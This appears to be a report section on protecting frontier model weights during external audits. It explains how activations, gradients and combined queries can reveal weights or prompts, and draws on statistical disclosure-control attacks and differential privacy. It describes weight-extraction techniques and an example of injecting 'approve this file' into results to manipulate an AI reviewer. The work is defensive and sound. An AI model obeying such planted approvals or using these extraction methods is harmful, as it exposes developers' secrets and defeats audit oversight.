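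A regression could reveal a model's weights even more directly. When an economist in Norway runs a regression on tax records, microdata.no automatically returns the coefficients, which describe a population. If an auditor regressed a linear layer's outputs on its inputs, the coefficients would be the layer's weights.

### What makes the weights harder to recover

Real models are more complicated than a single linear layer, and the complications protect some weights better than others.

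**Normalisation.** Before many linear layers, a model rescales the activations to a standard size and multiplies them by learned factors. This gives little protection if the auditor has the activations from before the rescaling and knows the formula, because she can rescale them herself. She would then recover the product of the learned factors and the weights, which is all a thief needs to run the layer. If the model instead rescales the outputs before she sees them, she loses their original size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, 4,097 suitable input-output pairs would still give her every weight except for one overall scale factor.

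**Nonlinear steps.** A feed-forward block, which makes up a large part of each layer of a language model, applies one table of weights, then a nonlinear function, then another table. An auditor who can record the values on both sides of the nonlinear function can use simple algebra to solve for each table separately, but this method fails if she has only the block's input and output.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes another attack, in which the attacker can choose a single block's inputs and read its raw outputs. The attacker changes the input in small steps and measures how the output curves. Each unit inside the block bends the output along a direction set by its own weights, so enough measurements reveal those directions. The attack worked on blocks from several independently trained models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free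 GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers weights from another common design, in which the block multiplies two sets of values together.

Both attacks work on a block in isolation, whereas an ordinary user can only send text to the whole model. But an auditor who can steer activations has some control over what enters a block, and if she can also record activations, she can see what comes out. Offering both tools could therefore be unsafe even if the developer considers each one safe on its own.

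Calculating a layer's weights by algebra requires both its inputs and its outputs, so an auditor who sees activations from only one place in the model can't do it. Goyal and colleagues found that one layer's activations were enough for a good lie probe and that adding more layers barely improved it. A developer could therefore let an auditor record one layer without losing much of the audit's value, provided she can't record the neighbouring layer in a later request.

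The last layer is a poor choice for this purpose. The model normalises its final activations and multiplies them by a final table of weights to score every possible next token. An auditor with those activations and the model's next-token probabilities would have the table's inputs and outputs, and could use them to work out the weights. Outsiders have already recovered this table from a commercial interface without seeing any activations, but only up to a change of coordinates, which the activations would also reveal.

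Internal values can help an attacker rebuild a model even when they don't reveal its weights directly. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a study of how to rebuild small networks, acknowledges that several stages of its method use gradients, activations or true weights from earlier layers, which an attacker with only the model's answers would not have. An audit interface might supply these values.

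### Activations also contain the text

Activations can expose the text a model was processing as well as the model itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations in standard language models. Someone with a copy of the model and the recorded activations can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time. They run every possible first token through the model, keep the one whose activations match the recording, then test every possible second token after it, and so on to the end of the prompt.

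*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tested a different method on last-layer activations. The method recovered the exact text in 73% of cases with its standard settings and in 96% with more thorough ones. The study recommends treating these activations as equal in sensitivity to the text.

Both methods need access to the model, so the developer is better placed to use them than the auditor. If an auditor ran secret test questions and left the activations on the developer's servers, the developer could reconstruct the questions. The rules therefore have to cover activations that stay on the servers as well as those that are exported.

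### Ranking the results of an audit

A file can't contain all of a model's weights unless it is nearly as large as they are. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 744 billion weights, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. One accuracy score takes up a few bytes. But a small file can still reveal other secrets, such as the width of a layer, which also fits in a few bytes.

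The table ranks common results roughly by how much they could reveal about the weights, from least to most. Its release rules are inferred from the algebra above and the practices of statistical agencies, except where it names a source.

| Result | What it could give away | Possible release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | One bit about the model, and possibly an unreleased ability | Release it if the auditor fixed the test in advance |
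| A probe's accuracy | How well the activations separate two kinds of text | Round it, and report how many transcripts it covers |
| Text explanations of activations | Little about the weights, but possibly users' messages, test questions or dangerous instructions | Have a person read every explanation, and exclude private conversations |
| Summary statistics | Little if each is a single number, but a whole layer if they include averages or regressions from both sides of it | Release single numbers, and treat lists of averages as activations |
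| A probe's weight vector | The layer's width and the direction linked to a concept | Keep it inside, where the auditor's code can use it |
| Attention plots | Which words the model connects and, alongside activations, some of its attention weights | Release coarse images of approved texts, without the underlying values |
| A sparse feature dictionary | A detailed map of the concepts in a layer | Keep it inside, and release descriptions of selected features |
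| Gradients | Activations, and in some cases weights | Keep them inside, and release single scores calculated from them |
| Activation dumps | Prompts and, from both sides of a layer, its exact weights | Protect them as strictly as the original text, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recommends, and keep them inside |

Even the top row isn't completely safe. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers weights from small networks using only the category that the network assigns to each input. The attack needs a very large number of carefully chosen inputs, and the basic method cannot recover some weights because the relevant parts of the network never switch on at the right moment. A single verdict on a fixed test gives an attacker far less information than the many labels this attack uses.

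A probe's weight vector describes the probe and not the model, but it can still reveal information about the model's activations because the auditor chooses the probe's training examples. If she trained it on one lie and one honest reply, the vector could be little more than the difference between two sets of activations. Requiring a minimum number of examples would make it harder to recover the activations for any one reply, though the number of entries in the vector would still reveal how wide the layer is.

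An attention plot shows how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the simplest design, the model scores tokens i and j as xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their activations and M is a table of weights, and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The log of the ratio of two shares equals the difference between their scores, so anyone who has the exact shares and the activations can write an equation for M from each pair of shares. Many current models also adjust the scores for the distance between tokens, which complicates the equations. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how far someone could recover attention weights from a model's outputs alone, but in a simplified setting with no immediate practical use.

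A sparse feature dictionary is a list of directions in a layer's activations, chosen so that adding up a few of them approximates the activations for any token. Researchers try to match each direction to a concept, such as flattery or computer viruses. A dictionary of 65,536 directions for a layer of width 4,096 would contain about 268 million numbers, 16 times as many as the table of weights in the earlier example. It could help someone who had stolen the model find and suppress its safeguards, although it would not contain the weights.

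Gradients rank low in the table because they can reveal weights without the auditor having to solve for them. In the two-input example, an auditor who asks how the layer's first output would change if each input rose slightly gets (3, 1), which is the first row of W. A gradient with respect to the weights instead reveals the layer's input activations up to a scaling factor, because for a single token each row of the gradient is a multiple of that input. A gradient of the model's final output with respect to its original input reveals less, since it combines the effects of every layer.

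A developer could apply OpenSAFELY's "highly sensitive" label to most of the results in the lower half of the table. The auditor's program could then use the activations, gradients and probes, but the auditor could never open them. A lie-detection audit would still work under this rule, because its main finding is a handful of scores. However, other experts couldn't inspect the probe to see whether it had learned to detect lies or something that merely accompanies them. They would have to submit their own tests of it.

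### The Pour Demain design

Pour Demain's auditing system would enforce rules like these. Alejandro Tlaie, a researcher at the think tank, had already argued for secure access to model internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), written with Jimmy Farrell. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes the later design, which has three main parts.

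The model runs in a secure enclave. The auditor reaches it through what Pour Demain calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of tools for examining the model's internals without exposing the raw weights. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, she could record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients with respect to its input, and see which "experts", or specialised sub-networks, handle each token. In a model such as GLM-5.1, each token passes through only some of the experts, so about 40 billion of the 744 billion weights are active at a time.

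Every result must pass through a governed exit, which restricts and monitors what leaves. The exit matters even when an interface works "without revealing raw parameters", because an auditor who can record the activations on both sides of a linear layer can calculate its weights.

The design includes a formal threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, and an analysis of the risks that would remain. It also offers three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently, in the hope that a developer that rejects one will accept another.

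Pour Demain considers the enclave technology ready for use, but says the interface still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap across the whole field between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that have been put into practice. Pour Demain proposes a small pilot facility as the next step. In November 2026, it and OpenMined presented a plan for a European pilot at a Brussels event, *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

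### What it costs to record activations in an enclave

Pour Demain has tested one important piece of the system by running GLM-5.1 in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 chips with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that records activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, which provided the enclave, published the results. Their headline result is that running time was 33% to 38% longer inside the enclave.

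The table gives their measurements. The times in seconds and the GLM-5.1 percentages in the last column come from different sets of runs.

| How the model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without the usual shortcut | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording activations with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

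Most of the extra time comes from turning off the shortcut in the second row. A graphics chip needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. Software for running models normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. But vllm-lens copies activations with small pieces of Python code that a replay would skip, so it has to turn the shortcut off and send every instruction separately. The enclave encrypts the traffic between the two processors, and many separate messages take longer to encrypt than a few. When the team turned off the shortcut without using vllm-lens, the enclave added almost as much time as it did with vllm-lens.

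McCann-Sayles and Verma think future versions could keep the shortcut for every layer the auditor isn't recording. That would help with a larger slowdown, which their headline figure excludes. Recording activations made the model about 3.5 times slower even outside the enclave. An auditor who moved from normal running outside an enclave to recording inside one would wait almost five times as long. The Brussels event advertised an overhead of only 5% to 7% on a model of this size, which matches normal running without recording.

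These delays seem tolerable for an audit, which needs far fewer runs than a commercial service. The test showed that the recording tool works in an enclave, and the team also demonstrated controls on access and on what could leave. The test did not show that those controls would stop a determined thief, because anyone can download GLM-5.1 and nobody had a reason to steal it.

A thief might also steal a model without sending anything through the exit. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from simple networks in an enclave by observing which parts of memory the program used and how many instructions it ran. The study did not test the attack on language models. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still provides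 significant protection as one of several layers of defence.

The size and shape of a result can also reveal the architecture. *Double Blind Evals* lists hiding the architecture during evaluations as a goal for future work.

### Who could check the results

Whoever checks outputs before release needs expertise in both security and model internals. Suppose an auditor asks to release two tables of averages, labelled "before" and "after". A security specialist might notice that the tables are suspiciously large, but it would probably take someone who studies model internals to recognise that they come from either side of the same linear layer. That person might miss weights that an auditor hid in the last few digits of a list of accuracy scores.

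The auditor could make the check easier by supplying evidence with each result, as German research centres require of economists. Her program could report which layers it read, how many transcripts it used and how many numbers it would release, and flag any results that come from both sides of the same layer. These requirements are inferred from the algebra, but a computer could check most of them.

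The developer's own researchers are the obvious people to do the rest, because they know the architecture and already have access to the secrets. Hurel and colleagues would make the developer responsible for approving access and reviewing query patterns to prevent outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues warn, however, that companies may have few staff experienced with such safeguards and that those staff may be too busy. The developer also has a stake in the audit's findings.

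Outside reviewers would need training and some form of accreditation. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes a body to certify auditors in the European Union, with voluntary pilots first and mandatory audits once they prove feasible. Such a body could also certify reviewers. Reviewers could train on open models by trying to reconstruct the weights from a set of proposed results, then comparing their answer with the real weights. No developer would let them make that comparison with a secret model.

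A reviewer who worked for several developers would herself become a security risk, because she would see the results that the rules are meant to hold back. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators could carry what they learn about one company's systems to another.

A language model could do some of the reviewing instead. *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests replacing a human intermediary with a trusted model inside a sealed environment. The model could read both sides' secrets, return only its decision and then be deleted. But an auditor might hide instructions to the model in her results, such as a comment that reads "approve this file". Until models reliably resist this trick, a developer should let the reviewing model block results on its own, but not release them.

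## How combined queries defeat restrictions on single queries

A checker who reviews one result at a time can approve a hundred files that are harmless individually but together reveal a secret. Since the 1970s, researchers have shown that this problem undermines almost every rule a custodian can apply to single queries. This matters for AI audits because an auditor may ask thousands of questions about one model, and every answer depends on the same weights.

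### One salary from two averages

An average hides individuals no better than a total does from anyone who knows the size of the group, because multiplying the average by the size gives the total. Say the 20 people in a department earn an average of $61,000, and the 19 who have been there for more than a year earn an average of $60,000. The totals are $1,220,000 and $1,140,000, so the newcomer earns $80,000. Statisticians call this method differencing. In general, if a is the average for n people and b is the average for the same group without one of them, that person's value is na − (n − 1)b.

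Rounding both averages to the nearest $100 would barely protect the newcomer. Each average could then be off by up to $50, so the calculated salary could be off by up to $1,950. In a department of 5,000 people, the same rounding would allow an error of almost $500,000, which would make the subtraction useless, but an attacker who can choose the groups will choose small ones.

### Trackers and minimum group sizes

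A custodian could refuse every query about fewer than k people. It would also have to refuse queries about nearly everyone, since an attacker could subtract those answers from the total for the whole database. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that these two limits together still don't protect individuals.

Denning and colleagues invented a college with 12 employees and a database that answers only queries about 2 to 10 of them. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database won't reveal her salary directly. But it will reveal the total salary of the five women, $90,000, and the total for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Denning and colleagues call the group of four a tracker, because it helps questioners track down someone they already know a little about.

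A general tracker is a single group that works against everyone in the database. In the college, the seven men will do. The questioner asks for the total pay of the men plus Dodd, which is $119,000, and of the women, which is $90,000. These two totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 leaves $15,000 again. If C is the forbidden group, T is the tracker and q is the total for a group, then:

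q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The tracker adds enough irrelevant people to each query to pass the size limits. It works if the tracker group contains at least 2k people and leaves out at least 2k, where k is the smallest number of people a query may cover.

Raising k doesn't solve the problem. A general tracker can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the records in the database, and Denning and colleagues describe a two-tracker method that can work until k exceeds a third. A database with limits that strict would be of little use to researchers. Trackers are also easy to find if the records are varied. In one medical database, ten characteristics distinguished 98% of the records.

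The German research centres would probably catch the Dodd queries, because they require researchers to report the size of every leftover group and every overlap. This check works if one person runs both queries in one project, but it is harder when two researchers each publish half of the calculation.

### How accurate counts can rebuild a database

Differencing and trackers work best when answers are exact, so a custodian might add a random error to each answer. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large those errors would have to be to protect privacy.

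Imagine a database of n people, in which xᵢ is 1 if person i has defaulted on a loan and 0 if not. An attacker chooses a set of people, q, and the database returns the number of defaulters among them plus an error, e:

a = Σ xᵢ + e, adding over everyone in q

Dinur and Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct all but a small fraction of the x values if the errors are o(√n), meaning they become negligible compared with √n as the database grows. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with n, so the attack can be practical.

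The attacker searches for a list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within the possible error. Suppose a list is wrong about a tenth of the people. In a randomly chosen group, some of these mistakes raise the count and others lower it. They partly cancel, but usually leave a gap roughly proportional to √n. If the errors in the database's answers are much smaller than that, some of the answers will rule the list out. After enough queries, only lists that are almost entirely correct remain.

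For a database of a million people, √n is 1,000. An error of 50 in a count of 500,000 is far below that level, so a custodian who wants to answer unlimited questions can't keep all the answers this accurate and still protect the people in the database.

### Two systems with fixed noise

If a database adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can average out the noise by repeating the same question. Two well-known systems tried to prevent this by adding the same noise each time a question was repeated.

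The company Aircloak sold Diffix, which stood between analysts and a database and allowed unlimited queries. Diffix calculated the noise in each answer from the wording of the query and the identities of the people the query covered. TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), produces tables from the census. It added the same noise to any two counts that covered exactly the same people, however the user had worded the queries. Both systems also hid very small counts.

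Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for breaking Diffix. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) tested the 2003 theory on real loan records from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. Diffix added more noise to queries with more conditions, so they used arithmetic on the identification numbers to select random groups of clients with few conditions. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, which was less than the square root of the size of each group they attacked. The groups had between 73 and 142 members, with square roots of about 9 to 12.

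*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses the noise in query answers to infer whether a target has a certain private attribute. The attacker compares pairs of queries that cover the same people unless the target has the attribute. Much of the noise cancels if the two groups are the same, but not if they differ by one person. Repeating the comparison with redundant conditions, such as asking for people aged 23 who are also at least 15, produces new noise without changing the groups. The attacker must already know several other facts about the target.

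Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way round TableBuilder's rule by averaging the answers to different questions. An attacker who wants the number of men in a suburb can ask for those under 60 and those over 60, then for those under 50 and those over 50, and so on. Each pair has the same true sum, but the groups contain different people, so they get different noise. Asghar explains in *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder* that seven age bands can be divided into two groups in 63 ways. Averaging the sums removes most of the noise. The attacker can then repeat the process without one age band and subtract the result from the first total, which reveals the count for that band even if TableBuilder had hidden it. For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested the algorithm on other data instead of attacking the live census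 tool.

| Test | What the attackers wanted | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Nissim, Diffix | Loan status of every client in four groups | 3,500 per group | Every value correct |
| Gadotti and colleagues, Diffix | One private attribute per person in four real datasets | Median of 304 per person | Correct for 87% to 97% of people |
| Gadotti and colleagues, Diffix, faster version | The same | At most 32 per person | Attempted for 55.4% of people, with 91.7% accuracy |
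| Asghar and Kaafar, noise of up to ±2 | Counts for 107 categories in synthetic data | 400 per category | All 107 correct |
| Asghar and Kaafar, noise of up to ±5 | Counts for 111 ages in a 1994 US census extract | 500 per age | 93.4% correct |

A limit on queries would have to be very low to prevent these attacks. With 100 queries per category, Asghar and Kaafar still recovered 104 of the 107 synthetic counts. They calculate that the noise must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of queries to withstand their attack. Answers to a user who may ask 10,000 queries would therefore need to be ten times as noisy as answers to a user who may ask 100. Differential privacy provides a formal way to set the noise according to the number of queries.

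### What the operators changed

Gadotti and colleagues report that Aircloak responded to the reconstruction attack by restricting the query functions analysts could use. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later redesign that doesn't let analysts specify which people a count includes. The redesign removes a central part of the Dinur and Nissim attack, but also some of the flexibility that made Diffix attractive.

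Diffix's designers responded to an early version of Gadotti and colleagues' work by saying that its assumptions rarely held in the datasets the designers had examined. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the attack in the table, which includes a check of whether its assumptions are likely to hold for each target.

The Australian bureau was more defensive, calling the researchers' claims incorrect and alarmist in a March statement (ABS, 2019). It pointed out that TableBuilder doesn't contain the entire census, and that the researchers had not considered all the tool's safeguards, including strict registration and monitoring of use. Registration can't have been a complete defence, since Asghar and Kaafar describe a guest version that anyone could use without registering, though it offered fewer variables.

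iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified* reports that the bureau had reduced the detail available in some TableBuilder applications, strengthened the terms of use and begun regular checks of the job logs. In April, ABS (2019) added that it had not told the researchers about all its protections. The undisclosed protections might well have stopped an attack on the live tool, but outsiders can't check that. Asghar argues for applying Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows how it works. An AI developer that relied on secret output rules would be asking auditors to trust protections they couldn't check, as the bureau asked the public to do.

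### When a refusal reveals the answer

A custodian could also keep a history of each user's queries and refuse any new query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a secret. Computer scientists call this query auditing. Asghar and Kaafar note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. An attacker can also scatter the important queries among harmless ones.

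A system that keeps a complete record of past queries can still leak information by refusing to answer a new one. For example, three employees share $30,000 in bonuses, and an analyst who knows the total asks for the largest bonus. If the answer is $10,000, she will know that each employee received exactly that amount. If it is higher, she won't know who received it. A system that refuses only when the answer would reveal someone's bonus will therefore refuse only when the largest bonus is $10,000, so she can infer all three bonuses from the refusal.

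*Query Auditing*, a lecture from the University of Texas, describes a solution called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the analyst already knows. She could have predicted the decision herself, so she learns nothing from it. In the bonus example, the system would have to refuse the question regardless of the size of the largest bonus. The drawback is that the system also refuses many questions whose answers would have been harmless.

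AI developers could make the same mistake with rules based on secret features of a model. If a developer automatically rejected any table with at least as many columns as a layer has inputs, an auditor could find the layer's width by submitting tables with more and more columns until one was rejected. The developer would avoid this by setting a fixed limit without reference to the width and announcing it in advance.

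### Approved functions and the DataSHIELD attack

Some custodians offer a short list of approved functions to try to avoid checking arbitrary code. DataSHIELD, a platform for medical research that began in 2009, works this way. *DataSHIELD*, a 2025 paper on how the platform limits disclosure, explains that each organisation keeps its records on its own server. An analyst sends a command to all the servers, and each runs it separately and returns a summary.

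The approved functions include the mean and the covariance, which measures how much two variables rise and fall together. DataSHIELD calculated a mean only for more than three people and a covariance only for more than six. It also required each value of a yes-or-no variable to appear at least three times. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* shows that an attacker could still use the two functions to reconstruct individual records.

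The weakness lies in the formula. For a private variable x and another variable y, the covariance over n people is:

cov(x, y) = Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ) / (n − 1), where ȳ is the average of y

The covariance of x and y is a weighted sum of the private x values. If the attacker knows everyone's y, she knows the weights, so each covariance gives her one equation. For 500 patients, the mean of x and its covariances with 499 suitably different variables would give her enough equations to solve for every patient's x. Each result covers all 500 patients, so a minimum group size provides no protection. An auditor who has the inputs and outputs of a linear layer can recover its weights with the same kind of algebra.

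### Regressions that fit one person exactly

Regression creates a similar problem. Custodians often block residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values. *dsSynthetic*, a paper on fake data for DataSHIELD, notes that users can fit a linear model without seeing its residuals. But if an attacker knows that a residual is zero, she knows that the predicted value equals the actual value.

An attacker can make a regression fit one person perfectly by including a variable that marks only that person. The coefficients then reveal that person's true outcome value. A checker could reject variables that cover only one person, but the attacker can get around this by combining two larger groups, as in a tracker attack.

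An attacker can use regression to find Dodd's salary in Denning and colleagues' college data, even though each variable covers several people. The attacker regresses salary on two variables, one marking all five women and the other marking the four women other than Dodd. Only Dodd is in the first group and not the second, so the constant and the first variable's coefficient add up to exactly her salary. The constant is about $14,857, which is the men's average salary, and the coefficient is about $143, for a total of $15,000.

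To catch this, a checker has to test whether any combination of the variables singles out one person. Software can do that for a single regression, but it is much harder to do for all the regressions that several researchers run over several years, especially when some use slightly different versions of the data. Blocking residuals doesn't help, because the attacker only needs the coefficients, which are usually what an honest researcher wants to publish.

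### Taking a layer from a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues also combined many individually harmless answers, recovering the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in query fees.

If h is the list of d activations that enters this layer and W is its table of weights, the scores for the possible next tokens are:

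z = Wh

A model may have tens of thousands of possible tokens but only a few thousand activations at this point, so the scores can't vary freely. Whatever prompts the attacker tries, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. If she collects enough lists, the number of independent ones stops growing at d, so she learns the width of the layer. The lists also determine W, up to a change of coordinates.

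One list of scores looks like any other customer's output, so a reviewer who checked each response separately would have had no reason to block any of them. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

The companies' interfaces returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, rather than the full list of scores. They also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both features had ordinary uses, but together they allowed the researchers to find the hidden scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. One defence that Carlini and colleagues suggested was to block requests that used both features.

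The attack recovered only one layer, which is not enough to run a model, but it needed only what ordinary customers could see. An audit interface would show more, so a developer would need to test its audit tools in combination before offering them, and check the results afterwards.

A remote audit system would also have to compare requests from different auditors. One auditor might record the activations that enter a layer while another records those that leave it, on the same public test questions. Each request would follow a rule that allows an auditor to see only one side of a layer. But if the auditors shared their files, or if a thief stole both, whoever had the two files could easily calculate the layer's weights.

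### Whether named and logged users would attack

The attacks on Diffix, TableBuilder and DataSHIELD are research demonstrations, and defenders of these systems reply that real users behave differently. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* accepts that a malicious analyst might be able to recreate some individual records, but its authors know of no case of anyone attacking DataSHIELD this way. Each server logs every analysis, so a custodian could identify and exclude the attacker, and perhaps her colleagues. The Australian bureau likewise told iTnews that it had no evidence that TableBuilder had compromised anyone's privacy.

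This record is encouraging but incomplete. An attack that uses only permitted queries involves no break-in, so a custodian might never notice it unless somebody studies the logs. Still, most accredited researchers would gain little from learning a stranger's blood pressure and could lose their careers over it. Gadotti and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of Diffix, also recommend monitoring queries and suspending suspicious accounts. They suggest charging for each query or delaying the answers to make large attacks more expensive or slower.

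Logs and the threat of a ban are weaker deterrents when the target is a frontier model. A competitor or a foreign government could offer an auditor far more than she would lose through a ban. It could also steal her credentials, and its queries would then be logged under her name. Because a leak of weights is permanent, logs help only if the custodian reads them in time to stop the attacker.

Model weights are harder to extract with combined queries than a fact about one person, however, because there are so many of them. Gadotti and colleagues could infer one person's private attribute with 32 queries because it was a single yes or no. A single layer can have millions of weights, and nobody could calculate them all from a few thousand rounded accuracy scores. A developer that counted every number it released, across all auditors and requests, would have a good chance of noticing an attempt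 to copy the weights in bulk.

That count would do little to protect a small secret such as the width of a layer. An honest auditor might work it out by accident from results she needed for something else, and nothing in the log would look suspicious. The developer would then have to rely on her contract and discretion, as it does with an embedded assessor.

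## Formal privacy budgets or rule-based output checks

A custodian worried about combined queries can either add calculated noise to every result and stop answering when the total risk reaches a limit, or keep its rules and human checkers and accept that they will miss some combinations. Differential privacy is the main tool for the first approach. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census, and the dispute that followed produced unusually good evidence on the drawbacks of a formal limit and the protection it provides.

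### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy compares two databases that differ in one person's record. Call them D and D′, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can therefore make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and smaller values give stronger protection.

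Suppose a bank publishes how many customers in a town have defaulted on a loan. A neighbour knows whether each customer except Maria defaulted, and thinks there is a 50% chance that she did. An exact count would tell the neighbour whether she defaulted. If the bank uses ε = 0.1, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the neighbour's estimate can't go above 52.5%. With ε = 1, it could reach 73%.

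The bank can achieve this by adding a random error x to the true count, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Maria can change the true count by at most 1, so she can change the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 when ε is 0.1 and about 1.4 when ε is 1.

If the bank answers a second question with fresh noise, the two factors multiply, and since e^a × e^b = e^(a+b), the losses add. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total loss of 1, and the neighbour's estimate could again reach 73%. A custodian can therefore set a total budget, subtract each answer's ε from it, and stop when nothing is left. To answer 1,000 questions on a budget of 1, the bank would have to use ε = 0.001 for each, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400.

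With more refined accounting, the noise needs to grow only roughly with the square root of the number of questions, provided the bank accepts a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. Asghar and Kaafar calculated that noise must grow at the same rate to resist their averaging attack on TableBuilder. Under either accounting method, the limit holds no matter what the neighbour already knows, which no minimum count can guarantee.

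### How the Census Bureau attacked its own tables

In 2010 the U.S. Census Bureau protected its census tables mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) count more than 150 billion published statistics in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. Many described single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The bureau considered the swapped records too sensitive to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that tables made from the same records were safer.

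John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, led the work that tested this assumption. The team searched for lists of people that would produce all the counts published in 34 sets of tables. Suppose a block's tables show two women aged 30 to 34, and a table covering only Asian residents shows one woman of that age. One of the two women must then be Asian, and other tables narrow down the rest. If only one list fits every table, an attacker knows that it matches the bureau's swapped file without seeing the file.

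The team could verify a perfect match in 70% of blocks. Small blocks are easier to solve, so these blocks held only 97 million people, about 31% of the population. The reconstructed records contained each person's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, but no names. An attacker would have to get names from another source, such as a commercial list of names, addresses and ages.

The bureau had simulated this second step between 2016 and 2018. It estimated that an attacker with commercial data could correctly identify the race or ethnicity of 17% of the population, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), an independent review. The share rose to 58% when the bureau used its own census file instead. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post about the dispute, reports 238 million apparent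 matches in this worst case, of which roughly 180 million were right. About a quarter were wrong, and the bureau needed its confidential records to tell which.

### Whether the attack beat chance

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the bureau had not compared its reconstruction with chance, which they likened to running a clinical trial without a control group. A random list of residents will also contain some correct combinations of age and sex, especially in a large block. They simulated such lists, and Ruggles reports little difference between them and the reconstructed data. In a reply to a critic, he added that an investigator who found that most of the reconstructed records were wrong would give up.

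Other critics challenged different steps. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, by Paul Francis, shows that anyone can predict many people's race by assuming they belong to the majority group on their block. Francis argues that this is an ordinary use of census statistics, not an attack. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each would attach different identities to the records.

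The 2023 paper by Abowd and colleagues largely answers these objections. In the blocks with a verified match, Muralidhar's alternative reconstructions don't exist at the level of detail the team used. Within those blocks, the team looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for every one of them, yet the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

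That is hard to explain by chance, but 3.4 million is only about 1% of the population, and the result doesn't show how much of the earlier 58% was luck. The National Academies also note that nobody outside the bureau is known to have identified anyone from the swapped tables. So the critics were right to distrust the headline figure, but the bureau was right that its tables exposed people, mostly members of local minorities, whose answers a neighbour could not have guessed from the block's majority.

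### What noise did to the 2020 census

The bureau replaced swapping with the TopDown Algorithm. The bureau first chose a few figures to publish exactly, including each state's population and the number of housing units in each block. The algorithm added noise to the other counts, treating people and housing separately. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative and the block counts added up to the county and state counts. It generated artificial records that matched the adjusted counts, and the bureau made its tables from those records.

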